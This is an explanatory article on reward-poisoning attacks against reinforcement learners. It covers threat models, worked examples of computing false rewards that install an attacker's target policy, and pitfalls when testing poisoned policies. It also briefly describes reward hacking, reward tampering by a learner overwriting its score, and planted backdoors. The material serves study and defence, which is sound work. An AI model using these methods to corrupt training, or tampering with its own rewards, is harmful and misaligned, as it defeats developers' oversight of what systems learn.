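# Reward-poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning

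## What is a reward-poisoning attack?

Reward poisoning is an attack on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The attacker changes the rewards during training but leaves the task itself unchanged. A program that learns from the false rewards as if they were real can end up doing badly at the real task, or behaving in a particular way that the attacker chose in advance.

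### How a learner uses rewards

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the task is in some state, such as the position of a robot or the layout of a game board, and the learner takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and produces a reward. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Many tasks run in episodes, restarting after each one ends.

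An action that pays well now can lead somewhere bad, so the learner aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterward. A learner that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

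Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates those values by trial. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. When action a leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the entry, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action a′ in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. The learner also has to keep trying actions with low estimated values, because those estimates may be too low. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes the highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. When a task has too many states for a table, a neural network replaces the table, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

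The reward r and the identity of the new state are the only things on the right-hand side of the update that come from outside the learner, and the attack works by changing r.

### One step of the attack

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, place the attacker between the environment and the learner. Each step of training then runs as follows:

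1. The learner, in state s, chooses an action a by its ε-greedy rule.
2. The environment moves to s′ and produces the reward r.
3. The attacker replaces r by r + δ.
4. The learner receives s′ and r + δ, and updates its table as if r + δ were the reward.

Here r is the true reward, δ is the perturbation (which may be zero on most steps), and r + δ is the observed reward. The reward channel is everything a reward passes through between the environment and the update. The new state s′ reaches the learner unaltered.

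Zhang and colleagues use a small task as their running example. It has five states in a row, and the learner can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to move right in every state. The attacker wants a learner in the left-most state to keep moving left, into the wall.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of one perturbation, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the left-most state, the table holds 0.40 for "right" and 0.30 for "left", and the largest entry in the neighbouring state is 0.50. The learner moves right.

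| | No attack | Attack with δ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Observed reward | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Fresh estimate: observed reward + 0.9 × 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| New entry for "right" | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Entry for "left" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Higher-rated action | right | left |

The two new entries for "right" differ by α times δ, which is 0.25, and that is enough to reverse the ranking. The error also affects the estimate for a step whose reward the attacker didn't change. The best entry in the left-most state is now 0.30 instead of 0.375, so the next time the learner steps into that state from its neighbour, the new estimate for that step is 0.17 instead of 0.2375.

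The effect of a single perturbation does not last. If the attacker now stops, the learner walks into the wall, receives a reward of −0.1 each time, and lowers its value for "left" to 0.235, then 0.173, then 0.115. After the third collision, "right" has the highest value again. To maintain the damage, the attacker has to perturb the reward again whenever the learner's experience starts to correct the table.

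Reward poisoning is less direct than data poisoning in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labeled with answers. There, an attacker can replace the correct answers with wrong ones, and the program learns to reproduce them. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a set of tutorial slides from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, makes this comparison and notes that the same method works on a program that learns by imitating recorded actions, but that most reinforcement learners do not learn this way. A reward only scores the action the learner took, without showing which action was right, so the attacker has to falsify rewards until the learner arrives at the wrong action by itself.

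### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model for reward poisoning specifies what the attacker knows, what it can observe during training, how much it may change the rewards, and what its goal is. Results that look contradictory often assume different attackers.

Zhang and colleagues study a white-box attacker, who knows the MDP's rewards and transition probabilities and the learner's algorithm with all its settings, but doesn't know the random draws in advance. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume a black-box attacker, who knows which states and actions exist but not how the environment behaves or which algorithm is learning. They argue that this is the realistic case, because developers often keep their algorithms private and the environment's dynamics may be unknown even to the learner. An attacker may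 also fall between these two cases, knowing the task thoroughly but not what kind of learner is training on it.

Attackers differ in what they can observe as well as in what they know. In the white-box setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sees the current state, the action, the next state, the true reward, and the learner's entire current Q-table. It can therefore make an adaptive attack, in which the perturbations depend on the learner's current Q-values. Xu and colleagues' attacker sees the state, action and reward of the current step, but lacks the memory and computing power to learn from past steps. An attacker on a live learner has to choose each δ before the next step, whereas an attacker on a stored data set can look over all the rewards before changing any. Zhang and colleagues regard the stored case as the easier problem.

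Almost any attack works if the attacker can change rewards as much as they like, so every serious analysis imposes a limit. Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each perturbation. Xu and colleagues measure the largest single perturbation and the number of steps with a non-zero one, and in their experiments they also track the total alteration within an episode. These limits are proxies for stealth and effort. Anyone who reads the logs would notice a reward of −500 in a task whose rewards run from −1 to 1. The way the total is calculated also matters. Researchers at MPI-SWS point out that an attacker who falsifies the reward for an action the learner ends up taking all the time must keep falsifying it indefinitely. If the attacker instead changes only the rewards for the other actions, the average change per step shrinks as training goes on, because the learner tries those actions less and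 less.

An attacker's goal may be to do harm or to install a target policy. Xu and colleagues pursue the first, cruder goal by trying to minimize the clean return (the total true reward a policy collects in an episode) of the best policy that the learner finds under attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack by the second goal, as manipulating rewards under a limited budget so that the learner adopts a policy that serves the attacker's objectives. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the target lists acceptable actions for each state, and the attacker can care about only a few states. They measure the attack's failure by the number of steps on which the learner's table still disagrees with the target.

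The two goals require different tests. A tester can check for a target policy by observing the learner's actions directly. The learner's recorded rewards don't show a fall in clean return because they have been falsified, so the tester has to score the policy on true rewards in a clean environment.

### Where an attacker could get in

User feedback is the best-supported access point in the literature because it requires no break-in. Zhang and colleagues note that recommendation systems often use clicks, purchases or viewing time as the reward, and that a conversational system may use the sentiment of the user's reply or the length of the conversation. In their hypothetical case, a chatbot compliments a user. A well-meaning user thanks it, which the system interprets as a positive reward, but a hostile user feigns anger to produce a negative one. Such an attacker has limited influence, however,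 since one person controls only the rewards from their own sessions and would need many accounts to corrupt more.

Attackers could also exploit other features of how engineers build these systems, though these examples are hypothetical. A robot may compute its reward from a sensor reading sent over a network, where an intruder could replace the reading. A simulator from an untrusted supplier could return false rewards along with correct states. When a separate service scores each attempt, as in much of the training of language models, anyone who compromises the service controls the rewards. Programmers also routinely wrap an environment in software that rescales or clips its rewards before passing them on, and a few malicious lines in that software could falsify the rewards.

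### Tay, and the missing real case

Zhang and colleagues' real-world example of a reward-poisoning attack, the chatbot Tay, is a poor fit. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and misogynistic messages.

*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the chatbot Tay worked. Its model trained on a database of human conversations, and each new conversation was added to the database and used for further training. Tay also had a "repeat after me" feature. According to the paper, Tay both parroted the user's phrase and added it to its vocabulary. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said that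 "learning" was hardly the word for a statistical process that recorded users' text, sliced it up and reassembled it.

These accounts disagree about whether Tay learned at all, but in both, users supplied text, and neither mentions a reward. The trolls gave Tay examples of what to say rather than false grades for what it had said. If this was poisoning, it was the supervised kind, with bad examples in the training data. Both accounts come from outside Microsoft, so the system may have used a reward signal internally, but they give no reason to think it did. Zhang and colleagues' source for Tay, *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), is communication research. It uses the episode to study how people saw a chatbot's personality and actions, and to re-examine theories of agency.

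If Tay is excluded, there seems to be no confirmed public case of a reward-poisoning attack on a deployed system. Xu and colleagues also motivate their work with a hypothetical malicious user. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since a victim who sees only the altered rewards may never notice the attack. Still, the evidence for the threat comes from theory and experiments rather than from recorded attacks.

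### Noise, false observations and reward hacking

Rewards are often noisy even without an attacker. Sensor readings fluctuate, and two users may react differently to the same film. If the errors average to zero for every action, the average reward for each action doesn't change, and Q-learning with a suitably shrinking learning rate still converges to the correct values, only more slowly. An attacker's perturbations don't average to zero, because the attacker targets particular states and actions.

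Even a biased error can do little harm if it affects all states and actions equally. Xu and colleagues use a naive baseline attack that adds a fixed amount to the reward at random moments, regardless of the state and action. They show that it is inefficient, and an example suggests why. Suppose the attacker subtracts 1 from the reward on a tenth of all steps. The average reward for every action drops by 0.1. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, every Q-value then drops by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The argument is weaker when the learner can end an episode early, since a penalty on every step makes a quick exit more attractive. The effectiveness of poisoning depends at least as much on which states and actions it targets as on how much it changes the reward.

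In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they disturb the state, the action, the reward or the model itself. They find that most attacks target the state, meaning what the learner sees, and relatively few target the reward. In the classic state attack, the attacker waits until training is over, then changes, say, a few pixels of a video-game frame so that the trained policy mistakes one situation for another and makes a bad move. Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't change the policy, so the good behaviour returns once the false pixels are removed. Reward poisoning changes the policy itself, and the fault remains after the attacker has gone. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because some attackers falsify observations during training, and others use poisoned training to plant a backdoor, a behaviour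 that appears only when they later show the policy a particular signal.

Reward hacking involves no outside attacker. The learner finds a way to collect a high reward that its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it collects might tip out its own bin and start again. The observed reward still equals the true reward, but the designers chose the wrong thing to reward. Scoring policies on true rewards would therefore expose a poisoned policy but rate the robot's policy highly. Reward tampering is closer to poisoning because the observed reward differs from the true one. In tampering, the learner's own actions change the reward before it reaches the update, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the score. Locking outsiders out of the reward channel therefore doesn't prevent tampering by a learner that can reach the channel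 itself.

Engineers also change a learner's rewards to help it train faster, a practice called reward shaping. Zhang and colleagues say that their framework applies equally to a teacher who adjusts rewards so that the learner finds the best policy sooner. The teacher and the attacker follow the same four steps of the protocol and differ only in the policy they want the learner to end up with.

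## Why must the damage be measured in a clean environment?

Developers usually judge a training run by its log, which records the reward the learner collected in each episode. During a reward-poisoning attack, the log normally contains the rewards the learner observed, including those the attacker changed. A policy that fails at the real task can therefore look excellent until a tester scores it on true rewards.

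### Observed return and clean return

Each observed reward is a true reward plus a perturbation, and sums of rewards split in the same way. If the environment produces the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … in an episode and the attacker adds δ₀, δ₁, δ₂, …, the observed return is

(r₀ + δ₀) + γ(r₁ + δ₁) + γ²(r₂ + δ₂) + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Averaging over the episodes of one policy gives the return identity:

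observed return of a policy = its clean return + the expected sum of the perturbations it collects

The identity also holds without discounting (γ = 1), which is how rewards are summed in most logs. Both sides describe the same episodes, because a policy that has stopped learning chooses its actions from the state alone and the attacker does not change the states. The attack therefore changes the policy's score but not its behavior.

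The log records only the sum of the clean return and the perturbations. An average of 80 could be a clean return of 80 with no perturbations, or a clean return of 10 with perturbations that add 70. Recording more episodes makes the average more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from the perturbations.

Xu and Singh (2023) use the identity in a proof in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the learner's action and the action the attacker wants. The observed return of any policy is then its clean return minus Δ · D, where Δ is the largest possible penalty and D is the policy's expected total distance from the target actions over an episode. D is zero for the target policy, so its observed return equals its clean return. A log can therefore be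 accurate about the learner's final policy without revealing the attack, because the false rewards all fell on policies the learner rejected.

### A task with two actions

Suppose a task has a single state and two actions, G (good) with a true reward of 1 and B (bad) with a true reward of 0. On 95% of steps, the learner takes the action it currently rates higher, and on the remaining 5% it takes the other. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 does this, since half of its random choices land on the preferred action. The attacker can make the learner prefer B either by adding 1.1 to B's reward or by subtracting 1.1 from G's.

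| | No attack | Bonus on B | Penalty on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward for G | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Observed reward for B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Action the learner settles on | G | B | B |
| Logged reward per step | 0.95 | 1.095 | −0.005 |
| True reward per step in training | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| True reward of the preferred action | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the log averages 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.095 per step, which is better than an honest run. With the penalty, it averages 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.005. The two attacks produce the same useless policy and very different logs. (They also differ greatly in what they cost the attacker.)

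The shape of the learning curve doesn't reveal the damage either. If the learner starts by trying both actions equally often, the logged reward per step rises from 1.05 to 1.095 under the bonus and from −0.05 to −0.005 under the penalty. In both runs, the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per step. A working learner raises its observed reward whether or not that reward is genuine, so a rising curve is evidence only that the algorithm works.

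Someone who knew that the task should give a reward of about 1 per step would find the second log suspicious. But nobody knows the best achievable return on a new task in advance, and a log that stays near zero may just mean the task is hard.

The problem is at least as bad when the learner trains on stored data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack that finds good and bad policies covered by a data set, then alters the rewards so that the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good. A developer who estimates a policy's return from the same data set will also be misled, however careful the estimate.

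### Large alterations that do no harm

The attacks on the two-action task change one reward and ruin the policy. The opposite is also possible: every reward can change, by a large amount, while the best policy stays the same. The standard example comes from reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can safely add any reward of a particular form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

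F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof relies on cancellation. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave −Φ(s₀), provided that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. That amount depends only on where the episode started, so every policy's return shifts equally and their ranking does not change.

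The five-state chain from the previous section shows that a harmless change can look alarming. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the final move into the goal gives a total reward of 1. The four states before the goal have potentials of −10, −20, −30 and −40, from left to right, and the goal has a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Perturbation | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most state into the wall | −0.1 | +1 | 0.9 |
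| State 1 to state 2 | −0.1 | −8 | −8.1 |
| State 2 to state 3 | −0.1 | −7 | −7.1 |
| State 3 to state 4 | −0.1 | −6 | −6.1 |
| State 4 to the goal | 1 | +40 | 41 |

The agent is now rewarded for hitting the wall and penalised for walking towards the goal, while each step back to the left earns a bonus of 11 to 13. Anyone reading these rewards would suspect sabotage, but walking straight to the goal is still better than hitting the wall forever, by 1.458. Walking to the goal has an observed return of 10.458, against a clean return of 0.458, and hitting the wall has an observed return of 9, against −1. Both returns have risen by exactly 10.

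So a perturbation of 40 can leave the best policy unchanged, while one of 1.1 reverses it in the two-action task. Damage also doesn't grow smoothly with the size of the perturbation. In the two-action task, a bonus of 0.9 on B leaves the best action unchanged, a bonus of 1.1 makes B the best action, and a bonus of 50 does no more harm than 1.1.

According to Ng and colleagues, only potential-based additions are safe without further assumptions about the task. Other additions can be harmless on a particular task, as the bonus of 0.9 is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by characterizing all transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

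The guarantee covers which policy is best, but a learner may not find that policy in the time available. On the altered chain, it must make three penalized moves before it discovers the reward of 41. The guarantee also fails if other software alters the rewards afterwards. Suppose a program clips every reward to between −10 and 10 before the learner receives it. The 41 becomes 10, and the observed return of walking to the goal falls to about −12.1. Hitting the wall still returns 9, so it is now the better choice. A tester therefore has to score the trained policy to determine whether an alteration is harmful, because inspecting the alteration is not enough.

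### How to set up the experiment

A fall in clean return is only meaningful in comparison with other runs. A sound experiment on a simulated task has five steps:

1. Train a learner without an attack.
2. Train an identical learner, with the same random seed, under attack.
3. Train another with the same seed, and perturb its rewards at random within the same attack budget.
4. Stop all learning, and score the three policies on true rewards from the same set of starting states.
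5. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds, and report the differences and how much they vary.

The seed determines the random numbers used in a run, including those behind the learner's initial settings and exploratory actions. In deep reinforcement learning, two unpoisoned runs can produce very different results, so the effect of an unlucky seed can look like a successful attack. Sharing a seed gives all three runs the same start, but they diverge once an altered reward changes an action. Matching seeds therefore reduces the number of repetitions needed, but some are still necessary. In their 2022 experiments, Xu and colleagues ran each condition 10 times and averaged the results.

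Learning has to stop before the test because clean rewards can repair a poisoned policy. In the previous section's worked example, three collisions with the wall, each with an unpoisoned reward, were enough to restore the right action. A test that allowed further learning would measure how fast the learner recovers rather than how much damage the attack did.

The random control tests whether the damage comes from which steps the attacker targeted or merely from disturbing the rewards. Once the learner in the two-action task has settled on B, the penalty attack alters 5% of steps by 1.1 each. A control with the same budget subtracts 1.1 on a random 5% of steps, which lowers the average reward of both actions by 0.055. G then averages 0.945 and B averages −0.055, so the learner stays with G and there is no damage. The damage from the penalty attack must therefore come from its targeting.

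Xu and colleagues compare the real attacks with the naive random attack from the previous section, under the same caps. An attack must skip any perturbation that would exceed a cap. They allow single perturbations larger than the range of average reward per step, because smaller ones might not affect any learner, but they keep the total alteration in an episode below the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The share of altered steps ranges from 0.5% to 20%. They try the random attack with both positive and negative amounts and report whichever did more harm. In most cases, the learner performed about as well under the random attack as with no attack.

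Such a control is easy to beat because it shifts the average reward of every action equally. A tougher control would use a random perturbation for each state and action, kept fixed throughout training. Like a real attack, it would change the task consistently, but it would have no target.

### Where the logger sits

The true rewards are available in a simulated experiment, but it is easy to record the wrong ones. Programmers build training environments in layers called wrappers. The innermost layer is the environment itself, and each wrapper receives the reward from the layer inside it, may change it, and passes it outwards towards the learner. An experimental attack is usually one more wrapper, which adds δ to the reward.

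The return logger is often a wrapper too. Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments, supplies one that adds up the rewards passing through it and reports the total when the episode ends. It can only count what reaches it, so the order of the layers decides what the log means:

- environment → logger → attack → learner: the log contains true rewards, or 0.05 per step under the bonus attack on B.
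- environment → attack → logger → learner: the log contains observed rewards, or 1.095 per step for the same learner on the same steps.

The same problem can occur without an attack in Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made learning algorithms whose logger is a wrapper called Monitor. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* explains that if Monitor is missing, the evaluation function counts rewards as they leave the outermost layer, so any wrapper that modifies rewards also modifies the evaluation. Applying Monitor before any other wrapper avoids this. The program warns when it finds no Monitor, but the check in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation* tests only whether the wrapper is present, not where it is. A Monitor placed outside the attack therefore prevents the warning but still records the poisoned rewards.

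Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* recommends giving the evaluation environment the same wrappers as the training environment. This is right for wrappers that process what the learner sees, such as one that rearranges an image's channels, because the policy would otherwise receive inputs in an unfamiliar format. But if the attack is itself a wrapper, following this advice also puts the attack in the evaluation environment. That environment needs to process states as in training but leave rewards unaltered.

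All of this assumes that the attacker is outside the environment itself. If the simulator came from a malicious supplier, even the innermost logger records false rewards, and a second copy of the simulator has the same problem. The tester then has to compute the score another way, such as by using the recorded states to check whether the robot reached the goal.

### How normalization contaminates the test

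Many learners train better when rewards have a steady scale, so programmers often normalize them. In Stable-Baselines3, a wrapper called VecNormalize keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation of discounted returns. It divides each reward by that estimate and clips the result to between −10 and 10.

An attack inside this wrapper changes the estimated standard deviation as well as the individual rewards. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 in a clean run and 8 under attack. A true reward of 4 is then normalized to 2 in the clean run and 0.5 in the poisoned one. If the evaluation copy uses the statistics of its own training run and logs normalized rewards, two equally good policies will receive scores that differ by a factor of four, and the tester will report severe damage where there was none. An attack that made the returns less variable would inflate the poisoned policy's score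 and could hide real damage.

Testing can also contaminate training. VecNormalize updates its estimate whenever its training flag is on. If the training and test environments share one normalizer and the flag stays on during the test, the test episodes change the scale of the rewards that the learner receives afterwards.

The wrapper keeps separate statistics for observations, which, unlike the reward statistics, are still needed at test time. A policy trained on normalized observations must be tested with the observation statistics from its own run, even if that run was under attack. Normalizing a poisoned policy's observations with the clean run's statistics could make it perform badly for reasons unrelated to what it learned. A tester should therefore carry over the policy's observation statistics, freeze them, and turn reward normalization off.

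VecNormalize also has a function that returns the "original" reward, meaning the reward the wrapper received before normalizing it. If the attack changes the reward between the environment and VecNormalize, this function returns the poisoned reward, so it does not avoid these problems.

### What to measure

Clean return is the natural measure when the attacker simply wants the learner to fail. An attacker with a target policy may succeed without lowering it much. Xu and Singh test targets of three qualities: randomly generated policies, policies of middling skill, and policies as good as an efficient learner would find without interference. They argue that a high-performing target can still be malicious, because the attacker may care about only one part of its behavior. With such a target, a study that reported only clean return might conclude that a completely successful attack had failed.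 (Clean evaluation also has blind spots of its own, even against an attacker who does cause harm.)

Agreement with the target policy measures the attacker's control, and researchers calculate it in different ways. Xu and Singh average the distance between the learner's actions and the target actions over all of training. For discrete actions, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, it is the gap between the two actions divided by the largest possible gap. The average includes the early steps, before the attack has taken effect, and any exploration. In the two-action task, even a fully successful attack would never score above 95% agreement.

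The step count that Zhang and colleagues call the attack cost is stricter than an average over actions. If the learner follows the attacker's target in only four of the five states the attacker cares about, every step still counts as a failure, whereas the average would give partial credit. The attack cost measures how long the attacker had to wait, and it is infinite if the learner never adopts the target permanently. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how much reward the attacker altered, and as the shaping example shows, that amount doesn't indicate harm.

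### Which version of the policy to score

A training run produces a long series of policies, and the experimenter has to decide which one to test. Xu and Singh point out that current algorithms don't specify which policy is the output when training ends, so people choose one by hand using various criteria. They therefore measure actions throughout training instead of scoring one final policy. Most developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and use either the last or the best.

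The choice can decide the result. In this invented example, an honest run would reach a clean return of 100.

| Checkpoint under attack | Observed return | Clean return |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 70 |
| Middle | 60 | 45 |
| Final | 90 | 10 |

The loss is 90 if we score the final checkpoint but only 30 if we score the one with the highest clean return, because the learner had picked up something useful before the attack overcame it. Xu and colleagues take the second approach, testing the policy after each epoch (a fixed stretch of training) and reporting the highest score. This standard is demanding because an attack counts as damaging only if it keeps every checkpoint poor. Their figures could therefore understate the harm to a developer who deploys the last policy.

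The highest of many noisy scores is also biased upwards. Stable-Baselines3's evaluation tool tests a policy on five episodes by default. If 100 checkpoints all had a true score of 50 and each measured score had a standard error of 10, the highest would typically be about 75. This bias affects both the attacked and the honest run, but it is larger for the run with noisier scores. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

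Picking a checkpoint by clean return also assumes a trustworthy evaluator. A researcher who simulates an attack always has one, but the victim of a real attack may have only the observed rewards, and in the example those favor the final checkpoint, the worst of the three. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation points to an example that saves the best model by its training reward, and a developer who used it under attack would be selecting for the attacker's success. The library can also end training once the evaluation score passes a threshold. If the attack has reached the evaluation environment, training may stop just when the learner has learned the wrong behavior.

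A developer with plenty of trusted rewards might as well train on them. Trusted rewards are often scarce, though, because each one may require a person to inspect the result or a robot to complete a real run. A few trusted episodes are far from enough to train on, but in the example they would be enough to recover the early checkpoint and its clean return of 70.

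## How can altered rewards make a bad policy look best?

To install a target policy, the attacker can invent a second reward function for the same environment, under which that policy is the best one. Whenever the learner takes action a in state s, the attacker replaces the true reward R(s, a) with the invented reward R′(s, a), so the perturbation is R′(s, a) − R(s, a). The learner then correctly solves the task defined by R′ instead of the true task.

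This works reliably if the false rewards are consistent. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, proved that Q-learning still converges under attack if the false rewards are bounded and the attacker always gives the same one for the same state and action. The learner ends up with the Q-values of the task that the false rewards define. Huang and Zhu call such attacks "stealthy" because they are hard to detect. The false rewards are consistent with each other, though someone who knew what the rewards should be could still notice them.

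### Working backward from the Q-values

An attacker who guessed at false rewards would have to solve the whole task after every guess to see which policy came out best. It is easier to choose the answer first. The Q-values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, ·)]

Here E averages over the states s′ that could come next, and max takes the highest Q-value in each of them. The learner has to find Q from the rewards, which is hard because Q appears on both sides. The attacker instead picks a table Q′ that ranks the target action first in every state, and rearranges:

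R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · E[max Q′(s′, ·)]

The attacker has already chosen everything on the right side of the equation except the transition probabilities, so calculating the false rewards takes one subtraction for each pair of state and action. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses this equation to prove that every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. In the paper's simplest construction, the target actions have a Q-value of ε and all other actions have 0. The false reward is then (1 − γ)ε for a target action and −γε for any other.

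On the five-state chain from earlier sections, suppose the attacker wants the learner to move left in every state. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the calculation is:

| Move | Chosen Q′ | 0.9 × best next Q′ | False reward | True reward | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, from any state | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Right, from states 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Right, from state 4 to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

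The last row differs from the second because the episode ends at the goal, so no later value has to be subtracted. The resulting returns match the chosen Q-values. A learner that always moves left receives 0.1 per step, which is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If it moves right once from state 1 and then goes back to moving left, it gets −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

The attacker can compute R′ without using the true rewards, which only determine how much each reward has to change. In a task with a finite table of states and actions, every policy, however bad, is therefore optimal under some reward function. The remaining question is how small the attacker can keep the changes.

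### Finding the smallest change

The attacker wants the false rewards to be as close as possible to the true ones while the target policy still wins by some margin. Writing π† for the target policy, the problem is to choose R′ and Q′ so as to

minimize ‖R′ − R‖

subject to, for every state s and action a,

Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ · E[Q′(s′, π†(s′))]

and, for every action a other than the target action,

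Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε

The double bars stand for whatever measure of size the attacker cares about, such as the largest single change, the sum of the changes, or the square root of the sum of their squares. Without the margin ε, the target would only have to be strictly better, and there would be no smallest attack because the attacker could always make the changes slightly smaller.

Ma and colleagues replace the max in the Bellman equation with the Q-value of the target action, which they can do because the last constraint guarantees that this action has the highest value. All the constraints are then linear, so this is a convex optimization problem and standard software can find the best solution.

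Ma and colleagues solve this problem for a learner that trains on stored data. The learner estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging, then computes the best policy for the estimated task. The attacker knows how the learner makes its estimates, and can read the whole data set and rewrite any reward in it. Every state-action pair must also appear in the data at least once.

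Their smallest example has two states. Staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the data set has one record of each action in each state. The attacker wants the learner to keep moving, and to rate moving above staying by a margin of 1. The best attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. It changes four rewards by 1 each, for a size of √4 = 2. They compare this with harmless reward shaping, which gives 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Shaping also changes four rewards by 1 each, so it has the same size, but staying remains the best policy.

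In a larger experiment, the learner uses 400 recorded steps to learn to control a simulated vehicle. With unaltered data it drives to one point, and the attacker wants it to stop one unit away from there. The attack succeeds with perturbations of total size 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves (both are square roots of sums of squares), or a typical change of about 0.04 to a typical reward of about 5.6. However, the attack required only a small change in behavior, since the target policy used almost the same steering rule aimed at a different point.

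The vehicle example also shows that the attacker can't always install the policy they want. This learner only considers policies in which the steering force is a linear function of position and velocity. Some of these policies aren't optimal for any loss function the learner can represent, so the attacker has to choose a target policy that is optimal for at least one.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, solve a similar problem for learners that maximize their average reward per step, without discounting. They assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the learner's algorithm, and that every policy keeps returning to every state. A task with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, too many to check one by one, but they prove that the target policy only has to beat its 100 "neighbors", the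 policies that differ from it in a single state. Computing the attack on a task of that size took 0.83 seconds on average.

Their bounds on the cost depend on how much better each neighbor is than the target. For the neighbor that takes action a in state s, define

χ(s, a) = (average reward of the neighbor − average reward of the target + ε) / μ(s)

or zero if this is negative. Here μ(s) is the fraction of its time that the neighbor spends in state s. The division is needed because a penalty in a rarely visited state hardly affects the average, so it has to be larger. Subtracting χ(s, a) from the reward of every non-target action is always enough to make the target win, which gives an upper bound on the cheapest attack. The lower bound is the largest χ multiplied by α/2, where α measures how much the possible next states overlap between different actions and states. If two actions always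 lead to different states, α is zero and the lower bound tells the defender nothing.

### Attacking through part of the reward channel

Huang and Zhu work with costs, which the learner tries to minimize, but the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. Their learner runs Q-learning, and the attacker who solves the minimum-change problem knows the transition probabilities and every true cost. Their example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve the learner can open or shut. Shutting the valve when the reservoir is full costs 30, because it risks an overflow, and opening it earns 5. The attacker wants the learner to shut the valve when the reservoir is full.

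They first calculate how much falsification the learner can tolerate. With honest costs and a full reservoir, the Q-value is 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it, a gap of 35.32. To close the gap, the attacker must move at least one of the two values by at least half of it, 17.66. Changing each cost by at most d moves each Q-value by at most d / (1 − γ), which is 5d at the discount factor of 0.8 used here. The attack can therefore succeed only if some cost changes by at least 17.66 / 5 = 3.53.

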